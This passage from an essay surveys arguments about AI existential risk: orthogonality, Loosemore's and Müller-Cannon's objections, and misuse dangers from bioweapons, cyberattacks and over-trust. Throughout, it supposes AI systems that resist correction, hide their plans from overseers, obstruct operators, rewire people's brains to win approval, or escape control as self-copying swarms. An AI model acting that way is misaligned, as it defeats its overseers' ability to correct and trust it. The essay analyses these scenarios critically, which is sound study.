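The redesigned machine would be what Loosemore called a "swarm relaxation intelligence". The machines in the frightening scenarios store their goals as explicit statements and choose whatever scores highest. In a swarm system, huge numbers of simple elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. Its concept of happiness would be connected to its concepts of consent, deception and harm, so no single badly worded statement could make it go wrong. Loosemore pointed to about seven billion people as working examples of this design, and said that no logical machine had come anywhere near human ability.

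Today's language models are neural networks, which are closer to his swarm than to his logical machine, and this makes the objection stronger than it was in 2014. They take instructions in ordinary language and interpret them with the same knowledge they use for everything else. If someone asks a chatbot how to make an elderly aunt happier, it suggests visits and music. In its best form, the objection is that the skill that would make a machine dangerous is also the one it needs to see what people meant. Persuading a guard to open a door takes a better understanding of human wishes than recognizing that nobody wants to live in a jar.

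### Knowing and caring

People who fear indifferent machines can accept nearly all of this. Rob Bensinger of MIRI summarized their reply in the title of an essay, "The genie knows, but doesn't care". When the machine discovers that its makers never wanted the drip, it will change its plans only if its goals give some weight to what they wanted, which is all that "caring" has to mean here.

Loosemore's contradiction disappears once we distinguish a machine's beliefs from its goals. Suppose a machine's goal is to bring everyone's brain chemistry as close as possible to a pattern recorded from happy people, and it uses a drug to do this. If the programmers show that the drug doesn't produce the pattern, the machine will try another. If they explain that the pattern isn't true happiness, it may agree and carry on, because its goal is to produce the pattern. Similarly, people don't give up contraception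 when they learn that sexual desire evolved because it led to reproduction.

A small calculation shows the difference. Suppose one machine's goal is to do what its makers meant. It scores the drip plan at 100 if they meant it, −1,000 if they didn't, and 0 if it does nothing. At first it is 95% sure that they meant it, so the plan's expected score is

0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45

and it goes ahead. Then the makers protest, its confidence drops to 50%, the expected score falls to −450, and it stops. A second machine scores the plan by brain chemistry alone, and gives it 100 both before and after the protests. The two machines can draw exactly the same conclusion about what their makers meant.

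This suggests giving a machine the first kind of goal. Loosemore proposed "checking code", a part of the program that compares the machine's plans with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky also thought this was an extremely good idea, but warned that it could go wrong too, because a machine trying to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore found it odd that a machine with orders to ask before acting would rewire people's brains before asking them. He is right if the machine must ask before every action, but if it only tries to maximise approval, rewiring is an efficient way to get it.

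Yudkowsky's story *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* has a cruder version of this trap. A device called the Outcome Pump brings about whatever future its user specifies, and avoids any future in which the user presses its regret button. When a wish goes wrong, the user reaches for the button, and a burning beam falls and kills them before they can press it. The pump understands nothing, but a machine with perfect understanding would also have reason to drop the beam if its goal were to prevent button presses rather than regret.

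Loosemore could give Bensinger a better answer. The reply that knowing is not caring assumes that a machine's goals are separate from its beliefs and unchanged by learning. That assumption was natural when people imagined programmers typing in a goal. In a system that learns everything from data, the goals may be made of the same concepts as the beliefs, so a machine that wants people to be happy would want better things for them as its concept of happiness improved. This could well happen, but training could also attach a machine's goals to its concept of a high score, and then a better grasp of that concept would only make it better at cheating.

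Some critics go further and say that MIRI should have changed its mind when language models learned common sense from ordinary text, since Yudkowsky had written so much about how hard it is to convey a wish to a machine. MIRI's defenders answer that the hard part was always getting a machine to care. The critics have a point, because a system that already represents what people mean gives developers a target for training. Bensinger's reply, like the orthogonality thesis, concerns only what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for moving from that possibility to treating hostile AI as probable.

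### The "no true Scotsman" charge

Some readers accused Loosemore of the "no true Scotsman" fallacy. In the standard example, a man claims that no Scotsman puts sugar on his porridge. When he meets a Scotsman who does, he says that no *true* Scotsman would. Loosemore seemed to do the same when he answered every story about a destructive superintelligence by claiming that no true superintelligence would be so stupid.

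Loosemore replied that the fallacy means inventing a distinction just to save one's argument, and that he had independent grounds for his. If someone reports that a sea slug bit off a swimmer's leg, one can fairly answer that no sea slug did, because sea slugs are too small and their mouths are too soft. Loosemore said he had examined the machine in the stories in the same way and found that no such machine could be built.

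This is a reasonable defence, and he wasn't attacking a straw man. Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, writing about an intelligence explosion in 2012, had compared a superintelligence to a "Golem Genie" that recognises only precise statements of rules and values. But the defence depends on the contradiction he claimed to find, and that contradiction exists only for a machine that is trying to do what its makers meant.

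Refusing to call such a machine "superintelligent" would not make anyone safer. In *Satori Before Singularity*, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan (2012) distinguishes a superintelligent system from one that is merely "super-powerful". A powerful but stupid system might turn the world into paperclips by releasing tiny self-copying machines that convert carbon. A superintelligent one might get the same result with ordinary factories, by discovering better industrial processes. Shanahan counts an out-of-control AI with superhuman power and little sophistication, which aggressively grabs resources, among the risks to human existence. Loosemore could reply that a stupid machine would be easier to stop. That seems likely if stopping it depends on outwitting it, but much less likely once something that copies itself has escaped.

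### Four kinds of machine

The objection confuses whether a machine understands what people meant with whether it would act on that understanding.

| | Would act on what people meant | Would not act on what people meant |
|---|---|---|
| **Understands what people meant** | A faithful assistant | An indifferent superintelligence, such as the paperclip machine |
| **Does not understand what people meant** | A well-meaning blunderer | A literal-minded machine that only pursues its target |

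The mathematician George Dantzig once used a computer to work out the ideal diet for losing weight, and its answer was to consume 500 gallons of vinegar. That was a good answer to the problem as he had stated it. The program had no information about what a diet was for, and it had no goal of helping Dantzig that such information could have served.

The objection is right about a machine that sincerely tries to help but keeps getting it wrong, because such a machine will improve as it becomes more able and learns what people want. More ability would not fix the diet program. If Dantzig's computer had known that the vinegar would kill him but its target had stayed the same, it would still have prescribed the vinegar. Fixing a literal-minded machine also requires its makers to give it a reason to act on what it understands.

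A control system might keep demand on a power grid below supply by cutting off the hospitals. If it was trying to carry out its operators' wishes, understanding them better will lead it to keep the hospitals on. But if it was only trying to keep demand below supply, that understanding will help it to predict that the operators will reconnect the hospitals and to obstruct them. Greater ability therefore makes an indifferent machine harder to stop without making it less indifferent.

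### Carbon dioxide and King Midas

In a September 2026 interview with *The Atlantic*, Geoffrey Hinton gave an example that seems at first to support Loosemore (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). He imagined people telling an AI to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent AI would decide that the best way was to get rid of people. A "really smart" one would realise that people had asked because they wanted a better world to live in, and so probably didn't mean for it to get rid of them.

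But the smart machine spares people only if it is trying to do what they intended, and Hinton didn't assume that it would be. He thought greater intelligence might make people safer if the machine's main concern were human well-being, but he said the main concern of AI systems at present is "to achieve whatever goal you give them". That could describe a machine that pursues the goal people had in mind, and leaves them alive, or one that pursues a lower reading on the carbon dioxide monitors. The second machine could understand the purpose of the request just as well as the first, and would also understand why it should hide its plan.

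Hinton also expects that a superintelligence, even one that cares about people, would often take control away from them simply because that is the way to get things done. People might then be well looked after but no longer in charge.

The King Midas problem is an older name for the same kind of trouble. Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, then found that he couldn't eat. Müller and Cannon credit the computer scientist Stuart Russell with applying the name to AI. The AI researcher Toby Walsh discusses the problem in *God AI* (2026). An excerpt on Live Science, *AI's 'King Midas' problem* (Walsh and Osborne, 2026), describes it as the danger that a poorly thought-out prompt leads an advanced AI to do something disastrous.

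Understanding what a user meant could help a machine correct for a careless prompt, but it wouldn't make the machine care whether the result did harm. In Ovid's version of the Midas myth, Bacchus sees that the wish will do harm and is sorry that Midas didn't choose something better, but he grants it anyway. Midas survives because Bacchus agrees to take the gift back. An indifferent machine would have no such mercy. The wording of the prompt may not even determine what the machine pursues. MIRI expects training to give a superintelligence the wrong goals, and a carefully worded request wouldn't correct them.

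### Whether the argument uses two notions of intelligence

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon made a more general version of the objection. They reduce the case for alarm to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They accept both premises but think each is true of a different kind of intelligence. A machine that escapes human control would need *general* intelligence, the broad kind that people have, which includes the ability to reflect on and revise one's goals. The orthogonality thesis is about *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. If "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

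Müller and Cannon tried to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the second becomes doubtful, because a person brought up to count grains of sand could think it over and stop. If both are about instrumental intelligence, the first becomes doubtful, because AlphaZero already plays board games far better than any human without threatening anyone. It has no information about the world outside the game, and it would have to go beyond the problem it was working on to become dangerous.

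Müller and Cannon illustrate this by comparing a foot soldier with a general. A foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, while a general has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. A dangerous machine would need the general's kind of intelligence, and they ask why it would not then think about its own goals too. They imagine a vastly improved Go program, AlphaGo+++. In the usual story, it can work out that it can't win if someone turns it off and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but it never thinks that some things are more important than winning at Go. They call it arbitrary to suppose that the program could have the first two thoughts but not the third.

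Müller and Cannon's complaint is partly fair, because writers who imagine such machines say a lot about how inventively they would pursue their goals and very little about how they would judge the goals themselves. But the general is an awkward example for Müller and Cannon, because she shows that someone can be extremely flexible in pursuing a fixed aim. She gives up a battle because she wants to win the war, and nothing in the story makes her ask whether the war is worth winning.

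The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied along similar lines. He couldn't think of any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal, so he saw no need for a second notion of intelligence. He agreed that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal and might sometimes do so. But the paperclip machine would judge any new goal, such as preserving ecosystems, by the number of paperclips it led to, and so would nearly always keep the old one.

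The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above this narrow standard. Häggström answered that if it did, making paperclips was never its final goal. Its goal would have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier project. He later admitted that this answer is a little circular, because it assumes that a mind can have a stable final goal of that kind.

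He did find one way to make the machine give up its paperclip goal. A stronger machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip machine adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. It offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, the size of the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise, if the paperclip machine obeys. The paperclip machine works out that accepting will lead to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal in order to serve the old one.

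Häggström also argued that the Go machine could consider all the missing thoughts, but would accept only the true ones. One of them is that killing all humans has "negative utility", which is false if utility means games of Go won. This doesn't answer Müller and Cannon, who obviously didn't mean games of Go. His argument is stronger when he gives the phrase a fixed meaning, such as a fall in the world's total pleasure minus suffering. The machine could then reply "Yes, but so what" to the claim that killing everyone has negative utility.

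The two sides agree more on practical matters than their argument about words suggests. Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very serious, perhaps catastrophic, damage if people design or use it badly. They deny only that such AI would be generally superintelligent.

### Whether moral insight comes with intelligence

"Yes, but so what" might not be a possible answer if there are moral truths that compel anyone who understands them. Häggström lists three things that would have to be true for this to protect people:

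- **Moral realism:** there are moral truths that don't depend on anyone's goals.
- **Moral cognitivism**, in the strong form he needs: any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover those truths.
- **Moral internalism**, again in a strong form: any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows the moral truth will act on it.

Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If it holds, most of his argument fails, and the paperclip machine would probably give up paperclips. Philosophers dispute every part of the combination, and Häggström is sceptical too.

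Müller and Cannon are more hopeful. They grant that people sometimes see what is right and don't do it, but they point to a tradition, including Kant, that expects better moral insight to bring better motivation. In their view, anyone who says that a superintelligence would see the moral truth and not be moved by it needs a substantial argument. They add that such a person would no longer need the orthogonality thesis. That seems right, but it weakens their own case, because it means the alarm could be justified without the premise they attack.

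David Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, argues that a mind that fully understood others' suffering would care about it. Sociopaths seem to be a counterexample, since they know that their victims suffer and don't care, but Pearce answers that their knowledge is incomplete. They can represent the fact that someone is in pain, but not what the pain is like. He contrasts them with people who have mirror-touch synaesthesia, who may feel a stab of pain when they see someone else get hurt. What he calls a "full-spectrum superintelligence" would have this capacity for every mind it met, along with mathematical ability and a sense of what matters. It couldn't wantonly hurt anyone, because it would feel the pain as its own. On this view, a paperclip machine lacks most of what superintelligence requires.

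This argument has some merit, since a being that has never felt pain may well be missing a fact about it. But an agent that feels another's pain has a reason to end the feeling, which it could do without helping, by looking away or by removing its own capacity to feel. Pearce also suspects that conscious minds depend on quantum effects in the brain, which he admits is not a mainstream view, and he doubts that digital computers can have experiences at all. An unconscious computer could therefore convert the world's matter into whatever its program called for without any insight into what it was doing. Pearce accepts that this is at least a theoretical risk. If he is right, the machines that companies are building will never be superintelligent in his sense, but they could still be dangerous.

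Shanahan suggests another way a superintelligent machine might be harmless. Without our biological inheritance, it might lose the sense of being a self separate from the world, as some Buddhist texts describe. He argues that this may be the only form a strictly superior mind could take, and he sees no reason to expect such a mind to want to copy or improve itself. The idea is attractive but speculative, and he accepts that people could still create any number of powerful and destructive machines that never reach this state.

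Even a machine with true moral insight might not keep people alive, because the moral truth might not favor human survival. Suppose the moral truth is that more pleasure is always better. A superintelligence that acted on it would have strong reasons to turn all the matter it could reach into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per kilogram. Human brains are far from the best arrangement, so everyone would die. Häggström recalls that Bostrom discussed this possibility in 2014 and suggested a compromise, in which people keep the Milky Way and the other hundred billion galaxies become hedonium. Pearce finds it unclear why a benevolent superintelligence would want "omnivorous killer apes" like us to walk the earth. Even Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't advocate it and note that it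 might not involve harming anyone.

Since nobody knows whether the Tall Order is true, Häggström thinks it should lower the estimated risk without removing it. He put the chance of an AI-related existential catastrophe within a hundred years at around 10%. He also reports researcher Stuart Armstrong's suggestion that the truth may lie between the extremes, so that machines which revise their goals tend to settle on one of a limited number of sets of goals. Designers would then have less freedom than the orthogonality thesis implies. They would have to find out which of these sets are good for people and start the machine with goals close enough to one of them.

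## The view that systems short of superintelligence are dangerous enough

A machine can cause a catastrophe without being superintelligent or having goals of its own. A person can supply the goal, or an officer may believe a faulty alarm even though nobody intends harm. People who hold this view tend to see the debate about what a superintelligence would want as a distraction from dangers that already exist or soon will.

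Two weeks after Coxon's resignation, the journalist Carl Franzen gave a simple version of this view in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026). He argues that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value human existence, which confuses understanding people with caring about them. But he also thinks people are much more likely to train AI for destructive missions and send it out themselves, and he could be right about that even if he is wrong about superintelligence.

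### Old weapons and faster machines

In *Is artificial intelligence really an existential threat to humanity?*, Geist (2015) drew on the history of AI research to argue that Bostrom's superintelligence was practically impossible, partly because he doubted that machines could improve themselves quickly. But Geist, a nuclear security fellow at Stanford, thought AI could threaten human survival without being smarter than people. It would only have to make the technologies behind the familiar threats of the twentieth century "faster, cheaper, and more deadly".

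His example was a Pentagon project to build drones that hunt submarines. A country with nuclear missiles on hidden submarines can retaliate even after a surprise attack has destroyed its bases, so its enemies have little to gain by striking first. If cheap drones could follow the submarines, that protection would weaken. In a crisis, the country might fire its missiles early for fear of losing them. This could happen even if the drones worked exactly as their makers intended.

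Geist didn't estimate how likely such a war was. He also said that researchers had struggled to build machines that showed much intelligence at all, which was fair in 2015 but is clearly out of date now. His argument about weapons has held up much better because it relied on little more than the technology in self-driving cars at the time.

A related argument is that the "super" in superintelligence really comes from a machine's equipment, meaning its speed and the systems it controls. A program with bad judgement might act in milliseconds and control a national power grid, while an official with the same bad judgement may need days to do much damage, has authority over only one office, and has colleagues who can step in. The fictional computer HAL 9000 could kill the crew because it controlled their life support. People who argue this way usually mean it to be encouraging, because although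 nobody can prepare for thoughts that humans are unable to think, engineers can study ordinary faults and build systems that catch them early.

However, the distinction between better equipment and greater intelligence matters less than it seems. Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance, so an ordinary mind running a million times faster in a million copies might well qualify. Its faults might be familiar, but it could still foresee and prevent attempts to correct it. The argument is more convincing for mediocre machines, which can be very dangerous if people give them enough speed and authority.

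### The mind that decides and the means it uses

The physician John Sotos takes this line of thought furthest in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*. He separates the "central system", which decides what to do, from the "peripheral systems" that affect the world, such as weapons, laboratories and words. An intelligence without any peripheral systems can't hurt anyone, however clever or cruel it is. Powerful peripheral systems are dangerous even with a mediocre mind in charge of them, or with none, as with an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs. Stalin was not superintelligent, but with the Soviet security apparatus he could kill a million people in two years, which he could not have done in Switzerland.

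Bostrom imagined a superintelligence that designs a deadly microbe and tricks people into making it. Sotos replies that malicious people with savant software could carry out the same plan sooner, using their own staff and equipment. He would therefore spend limited resources first on controlling the means of destruction, and he calls worries about superintelligence "at most secondary, and possibly superfluous".

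He supports this with a formula. Suppose N people are each able to end civilization, and each has a small probability P of doing so in any year. The median time until one of them does it is approximately

0.69 / (N × P)

With 3,000 biologists and a P of one in a million, that comes to 231 years. A superintelligence no more dangerous than one of these biologists would shorten it by only 28 days.

People who fear superintelligence expect it to be more dangerous than one biologist. Sotos also considers a machine with a 5% chance of ending civilization each year, which is equivalent to 50,000 more biologists. He answers that a world with 50,000 such people is closer and more probable than murderous software. But by his formula, adding this machine to the world with 3,000 biologists cuts the median survival time of civilization from 231 years to about 13. The machine makes little difference only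 if the danger is already very high. Sotos counts about 180,000 people who published regularly on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If all of them could end civilization, each with the same one-in-a-million annual chance of doing so, the median would be just under four years, and the machine would reduce it to three.

If 180,000 people had posed that risk from the end of 2015, civilization would have had about a 14% chance of lasting until the end of 2026. It did last, so probably far fewer people have the ability, or those who have it are much less likely to use it. Sotos describes his numbers as speculative.

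His more general point is that risk has a ceiling. If people are almost certain to destroy civilization first, a superintelligence can't add much. Suppose that people with narrow AI bring a 2% risk of catastrophe each year. The chance of getting through 20 years is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so the risk over the whole period is about 33%. Now suppose a superintelligence arrives at the end of those 20 years and brings a 90% risk. It can only do so in the 67% of cases where civilization is still standing, so it adds

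0.67 × 90 ≈ 60 percentage points

and the total risk is about 93%. The result changes a lot with the yearly risk from people:

| Yearly risk from people with narrow AI | Risk over 20 years | Percentage points a superintelligence then adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 88 |
| 2% | 33% | 60 |
| 5% | 64% | 32 |
| 10% | 88% | 11 |

The earlier risk is larger only if it exceeds about 3% a year. The comparison also depends on when the superintelligence arrives. After five years, a yearly risk of 2% adds up to less than 10%, and a superintelligence arriving then adds another 81 percentage points. So superintelligence is unimportant only if it is far off or the other dangers are extremely high, and Sotos doesn't show either.

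He also counts the collapse of civilization and the extinction of humanity as the same kind of event. If only one in twenty of the earlier catastrophes would kill everyone, the 33% includes less than a 2% risk of extinction, while the superintelligence could still add 60 percentage points of extinction risk. What each danger could do therefore matters to anyone who thinks extinction is much worse than collapse.

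### Biological weapons

Sotos worries most about biotechnology, because many more people can use it than can launch nuclear missiles. AI would make this worse only if it helped people do laboratory work they couldn't do otherwise. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) with 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. One group had only the internet, while the other also had leading language models from three companies, without the usual safety filters.

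The AI did not significantly change how many people finished the core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks. Over the weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them.

Still, nine successes are too few to rule out a moderate effect. When Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. The trial is good evidence that a model's high score on a written biology test doesn't mean it can turn a beginner into a competent laboratory worker. But the trial tested only beginners, using models from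 mid-2025. A trained biologist already has the practical skills the beginners lacked and might get more out of a model's knowledge.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for the danger that its models could contribute to chemical or biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon of this kind. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new ones. In September 2026, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that its Claude Mythos 5.1 model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

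The first of these judgements does not necessarily contradict the trial. Mythos 5.1 is about a year newer than the models in the trial, and a company deciding which safeguards to use has good reason to assume the worst. A judgement that a model "could" help is also weaker than a finding that it did.

Anthropic tested whether the next version, Mythos 5.2, had reached the second threshold by having participants work with it on difficult research problems. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier Claude model. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new or important. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the model falls short of CB-2,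 but he is not convinced that this method would give advance warning of a model that suddenly overcame these weaknesses.

Anthropic had already admitted a similar difficulty. The company was less confident than before in its assessment of an unreleased system because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in ability, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

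Safeguards reduce the danger if they are switched on. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable 5.2, the public version of the latest model, has strong protections against biological misuse, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in the company's own protections, when nobody needed to outwit the filters because they weren't running. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that the company also banned accounts after investigating five cases in which researchers had used Claude for biology that might help with weapons. Whether it would help is uncertain, since the same research can often lead to a medicine or a weapon.

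Of the dangers that need no superintelligence, a deliberate pandemic seems the most likely to kill everyone. Sotos argues that defence is slower than attack, because a treatment has to be safe and a disease can spread before anyone has developed one. No known disease has come close to killing all humans, but that doesn't prove a worse one is impossible. An acquaintance of his with a doctorate in molecular genetics thought that someone with similar training and a billion dollars could kill 95% of humanity.

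Even if this guess is right, about 400 million people would survive. Killing them too would be much harder, because some live in remote places and others would isolate themselves. A disease can't track them down, and neither can an attacker who dies in the pandemic. Very few people want to kill everyone, including themselves. Extinction this way is therefore possible but unlikely, and an appalling number of deaths short of extinction is much more likely.

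### Attacks on software

AI-assisted attacks on computers are already common, and the evidence about them is much better. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attacks by criminals, suspected state groups and a politically motivated individual. Anthropic says some of these campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. In one case, criminals broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another, Russian-linked spies used AI to rewrite their malicious software whenever a security product detected it. The attackers used weaker models than Fable and Mythos.

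Anthropic can see only the attackers who use its products, and it chose to publish its most notable cases, so we can't use these cases to estimate how common such attacks are. They do show that a system far short of Bostrom's definition of superintelligence can help with serious attacks. The attackers wanted money, secrets or political influence, and they generally needed their victims' computers to keep working.

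A single weakness in widely used software could expose far more victims at once. Suppose researchers use AI to find a serious flaw in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of websites, and report it to PHP's developers. If word leaks before the developers release a fix, attackers might use AI to find the same flaw and exploit it while most websites are still unprotected.

Even then, defenders could limit the damage. They won't always find such flaws first, but they have the same tools as the attackers, and one repair can protect millions of sites at once. Website owners who can't install it immediately could restrict access to their sites until they do.

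Axios reported that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August 2026 because it could not rule out that the model had critical cyberattack abilities.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a more dramatic warning in an essay published in September, a few days after Coxon resigned. According to Franzen, he said a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Amodei called for companies and countries to work together to slow the development of the most advanced systems, so he evidently took the possibility seriously. His own company would also have to slow down, which makes it harder to dismiss the warning as advertising.

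A swarm like this might need little more than great skill at breaking into computers and copying itself. It could be following a criminal's orders or have escaped human control. If it had escaped, the danger would overlap with the one feared from an indifferent superintelligence, since the swarm would be pursuing something nobody wanted.

Control of the internet would give an attacker enormous power to do harm, because the systems that supply food, water and electricity depend on it. Sotos complains that many of these systems lack anything like the safeguards on nuclear weapons, but concedes that civilization got along perfectly well in 1995 without depending on a global network. This suggests that people could adapt in the long run, but the first month might be harder, because many businesses and hospitals have since given up the paper records and spare staff that once let them work without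 computers. Many people could die if supplies failed for long enough. An attack on software alone seems unlikely to kill everyone, since survivors could disconnect machines, repair them or do without.

### Trusting machines too much

A machine can also do great harm because people think it is more capable than it is. Bundy (2017), in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity*, argues that the danger comes from machines that are too dumb. If a program beats everyone at Go, people assume it is clever in other ways, because a human champion would be. They may then rely on it in situations its designers never considered. For example, a medical program might recommend the wrong treatment for a disease it wasn't designed to handle, and the doctor might follow the advice.

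The mistake Bundy describes may be easier to make now than when he wrote, because chatbots can discuss almost any subject. Everyone could see that the chess computer Deep Blue could not answer medical questions, whereas a chatbot can answer them just as fluently when it is wrong. Today's systems also cover far more subjects than Bundy expected, so trusting them is more often justified. As people find the answers reliable, they may stop checking them, and the rare mistakes may go unnoticed for longer.

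Bundy thought that dumb machines usually threaten individuals, not humanity. He made an exception for a machine with the authority to use weapons of mass destruction. In 1983, US President Ronald Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a system of satellites and lasers that would destroy Soviet missiles soon after launch. It would have had only seconds to act, too little time for a person to check whether the attack was real. Bundy and many other computer scientists warned that a false alarm would probably start the war that the system was meant to prevent. Earlier warning systems had mistaken a rising moon and a flock of geese for an attack, but people were there to stop any retaliation.

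The moon and the geese fooled fairly simple machines, not a superintelligence, and the outcome depended on how much authority those machines had. Commanders with a more accurate detector might decide that they no longer needed a human check. Suppose that a detector gives one false alarm a year and a person catches 99 out of 100. On average, one gets through every century. If a new detector gives one false alarm every ten years and the commanders remove the person, one gets through every ten years, which is ten times as often as before.

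Some people already want to remove the human check from smaller weapons. Anthropic banned a Russia-based team that had used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones. The team designed the drones to choose targets, including people, and attack without a human decision. It had tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real hardware, but Anthropic didn't report any use in combat. Drones like these could kill many people by mistake, but they wouldn't threaten humanity as a whole unless they set off a larger war.

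A failure can spread when automatic systems react to one another. Bundy's example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when competing firms' fast trading programs contributed to a sudden collapse in share prices. Power and water systems could fail similarly if their operators gave too much control to programs they didn't understand. Such failures could be deadly, but they would be local or temporary compared with a nuclear war. Even a nuclear war, which could destroy much of civilization, would probably leave survivors far from the fighting.

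Bundy proposes ordinary engineering remedies. He wants each system to recognise when it is outside its competence, warn its users and explain its reasoning in terms they can follow. These measures could help a great deal with an honest but limited machine, but they wouldn't help with one that had its own reasons to mislead its users.

### Whether people would recover

People who consider indifferent superintelligence the greater danger reply that humanity could recover from nearly all of these disasters. After a power grid failure or even a terrible pandemic, the survivors could rebuild and take precautions against a repeat. An indifferent superintelligence would still exist after its first attack, and it could stop survivors from rebuilding in any way that interfered with its goals.

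The possibility of recovery is the best reason to treat the two kinds of danger differently, but recovery isn't guaranteed. Sotos uses "collapse" to mean a loss of technology so severe that people might no longer be able to send signals to other stars. Nobody knows how long it would take to regain that technology, or whether a damaged society would survive its next disaster. A world recovering from a war might also be more suspicious and divided, and so less able to agree on rules for superintelligence once it regained the means to build one.

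Even a disaster that humanity recovers from can cause more expected deaths than the risk of extinction, if it is likely enough. A 10% chance of a disaster that kills a billion people means 100 million expected deaths, while a 1% chance of extinction, with a world population of eight billion, means 80 million. Someone who counts only people alive today could reasonably give priority to the smaller disaster, but someone who also counts the generations that extinction would prevent will nearly always put extinction first. Much of the disagreement about which danger is central may therefore remain even if everyone agrees on the probabilities.

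Some precautions work against both kinds of danger. Sotos argues that limits on destructive technology could delay even a superintelligence. If its plan requires billions of doses of a drug or a transmitter on every street, its intelligence won't let it produce them instantly, and people might stop it in the meantime. People who fear superintelligence therefore have a good reason to care about laboratory security and weapons control. But the delay helps only if someone notices the plan, which the machine would have good reason to hide.

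## The view that there will be no intelligence explosion

People who fear indifferent machines usually expect machine ability to rise rapidly, leaving little time to notice and correct a mistake. Some critics think this will never happen. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. He doubts the singularity hypothesis, the claim that self-improving machines will soon become vastly more intelligent than humans, because their abilities would have to grow very fast for a long time.

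Thorstad considers this claim extraordinary and wants correspondingly strong evidence for it. A period of very fast growth isn't enough, because such periods often end. For example, a famous 1960 model extrapolated the growth of the world's population to an infinite number of people in 2026, but the actual population in 2026 is about eight billion.

### One equation for fast and slow growth

Much recent work on self-improvement uses a single equation:

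dI/dt = cIʳ

Here I is the machines' ability, dI/dt is the speed at which it rises, and c is a constant that sets the initial pace. The exponent r determines how much a gain in ability speeds up further gains. Doubling ability doubles the speed of improvement if r is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if r is 0.5.

Suppose I and c are both 1 at the start. With r = 0.5, I = (1 + t/2)², which reaches 36 at t = 10. With r = 1, growth is exponential, and I reaches e¹⁰, or about 22,000, at t = 10. With r = 1.5, I = 1/(1 − t/2)², which becomes infinite at t = 2.

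| r | I at time 1 | I at time 1.9 | I at time 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2.9 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 3.8 | 36 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 6.7 | about 22,000 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 400 | infinite since time 2 |

No real machine will become infinitely able. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) takes the equation's prediction of infinite ability as a sign that something missing from the equation, such as a physical limit, must take over first. But the equation could still be accurate until that happens, while ability rises enormously.

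Bostrom's 2014 book has a similar model, in which a machine's speed of improvement is the effort put into improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. If effort grows in proportion to ability and recalcitrance stays constant, r is 1. Bostrom gets an explosion by supposing that recalcitrance falls as ability rises, which makes r equal to 2. He based this on the history of computing, where capacity had doubled about every 18 months with what he supposed was roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort was nowhere near constant. By 2014, each unit of research on computer chips produced only an eighteenth as much progress as in 1971, and the industry kept up the pace by spending vastly more. This is a good objection to an r of 2, but any r above 1 would be enough for an explosion.

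### Whether good ideas run out

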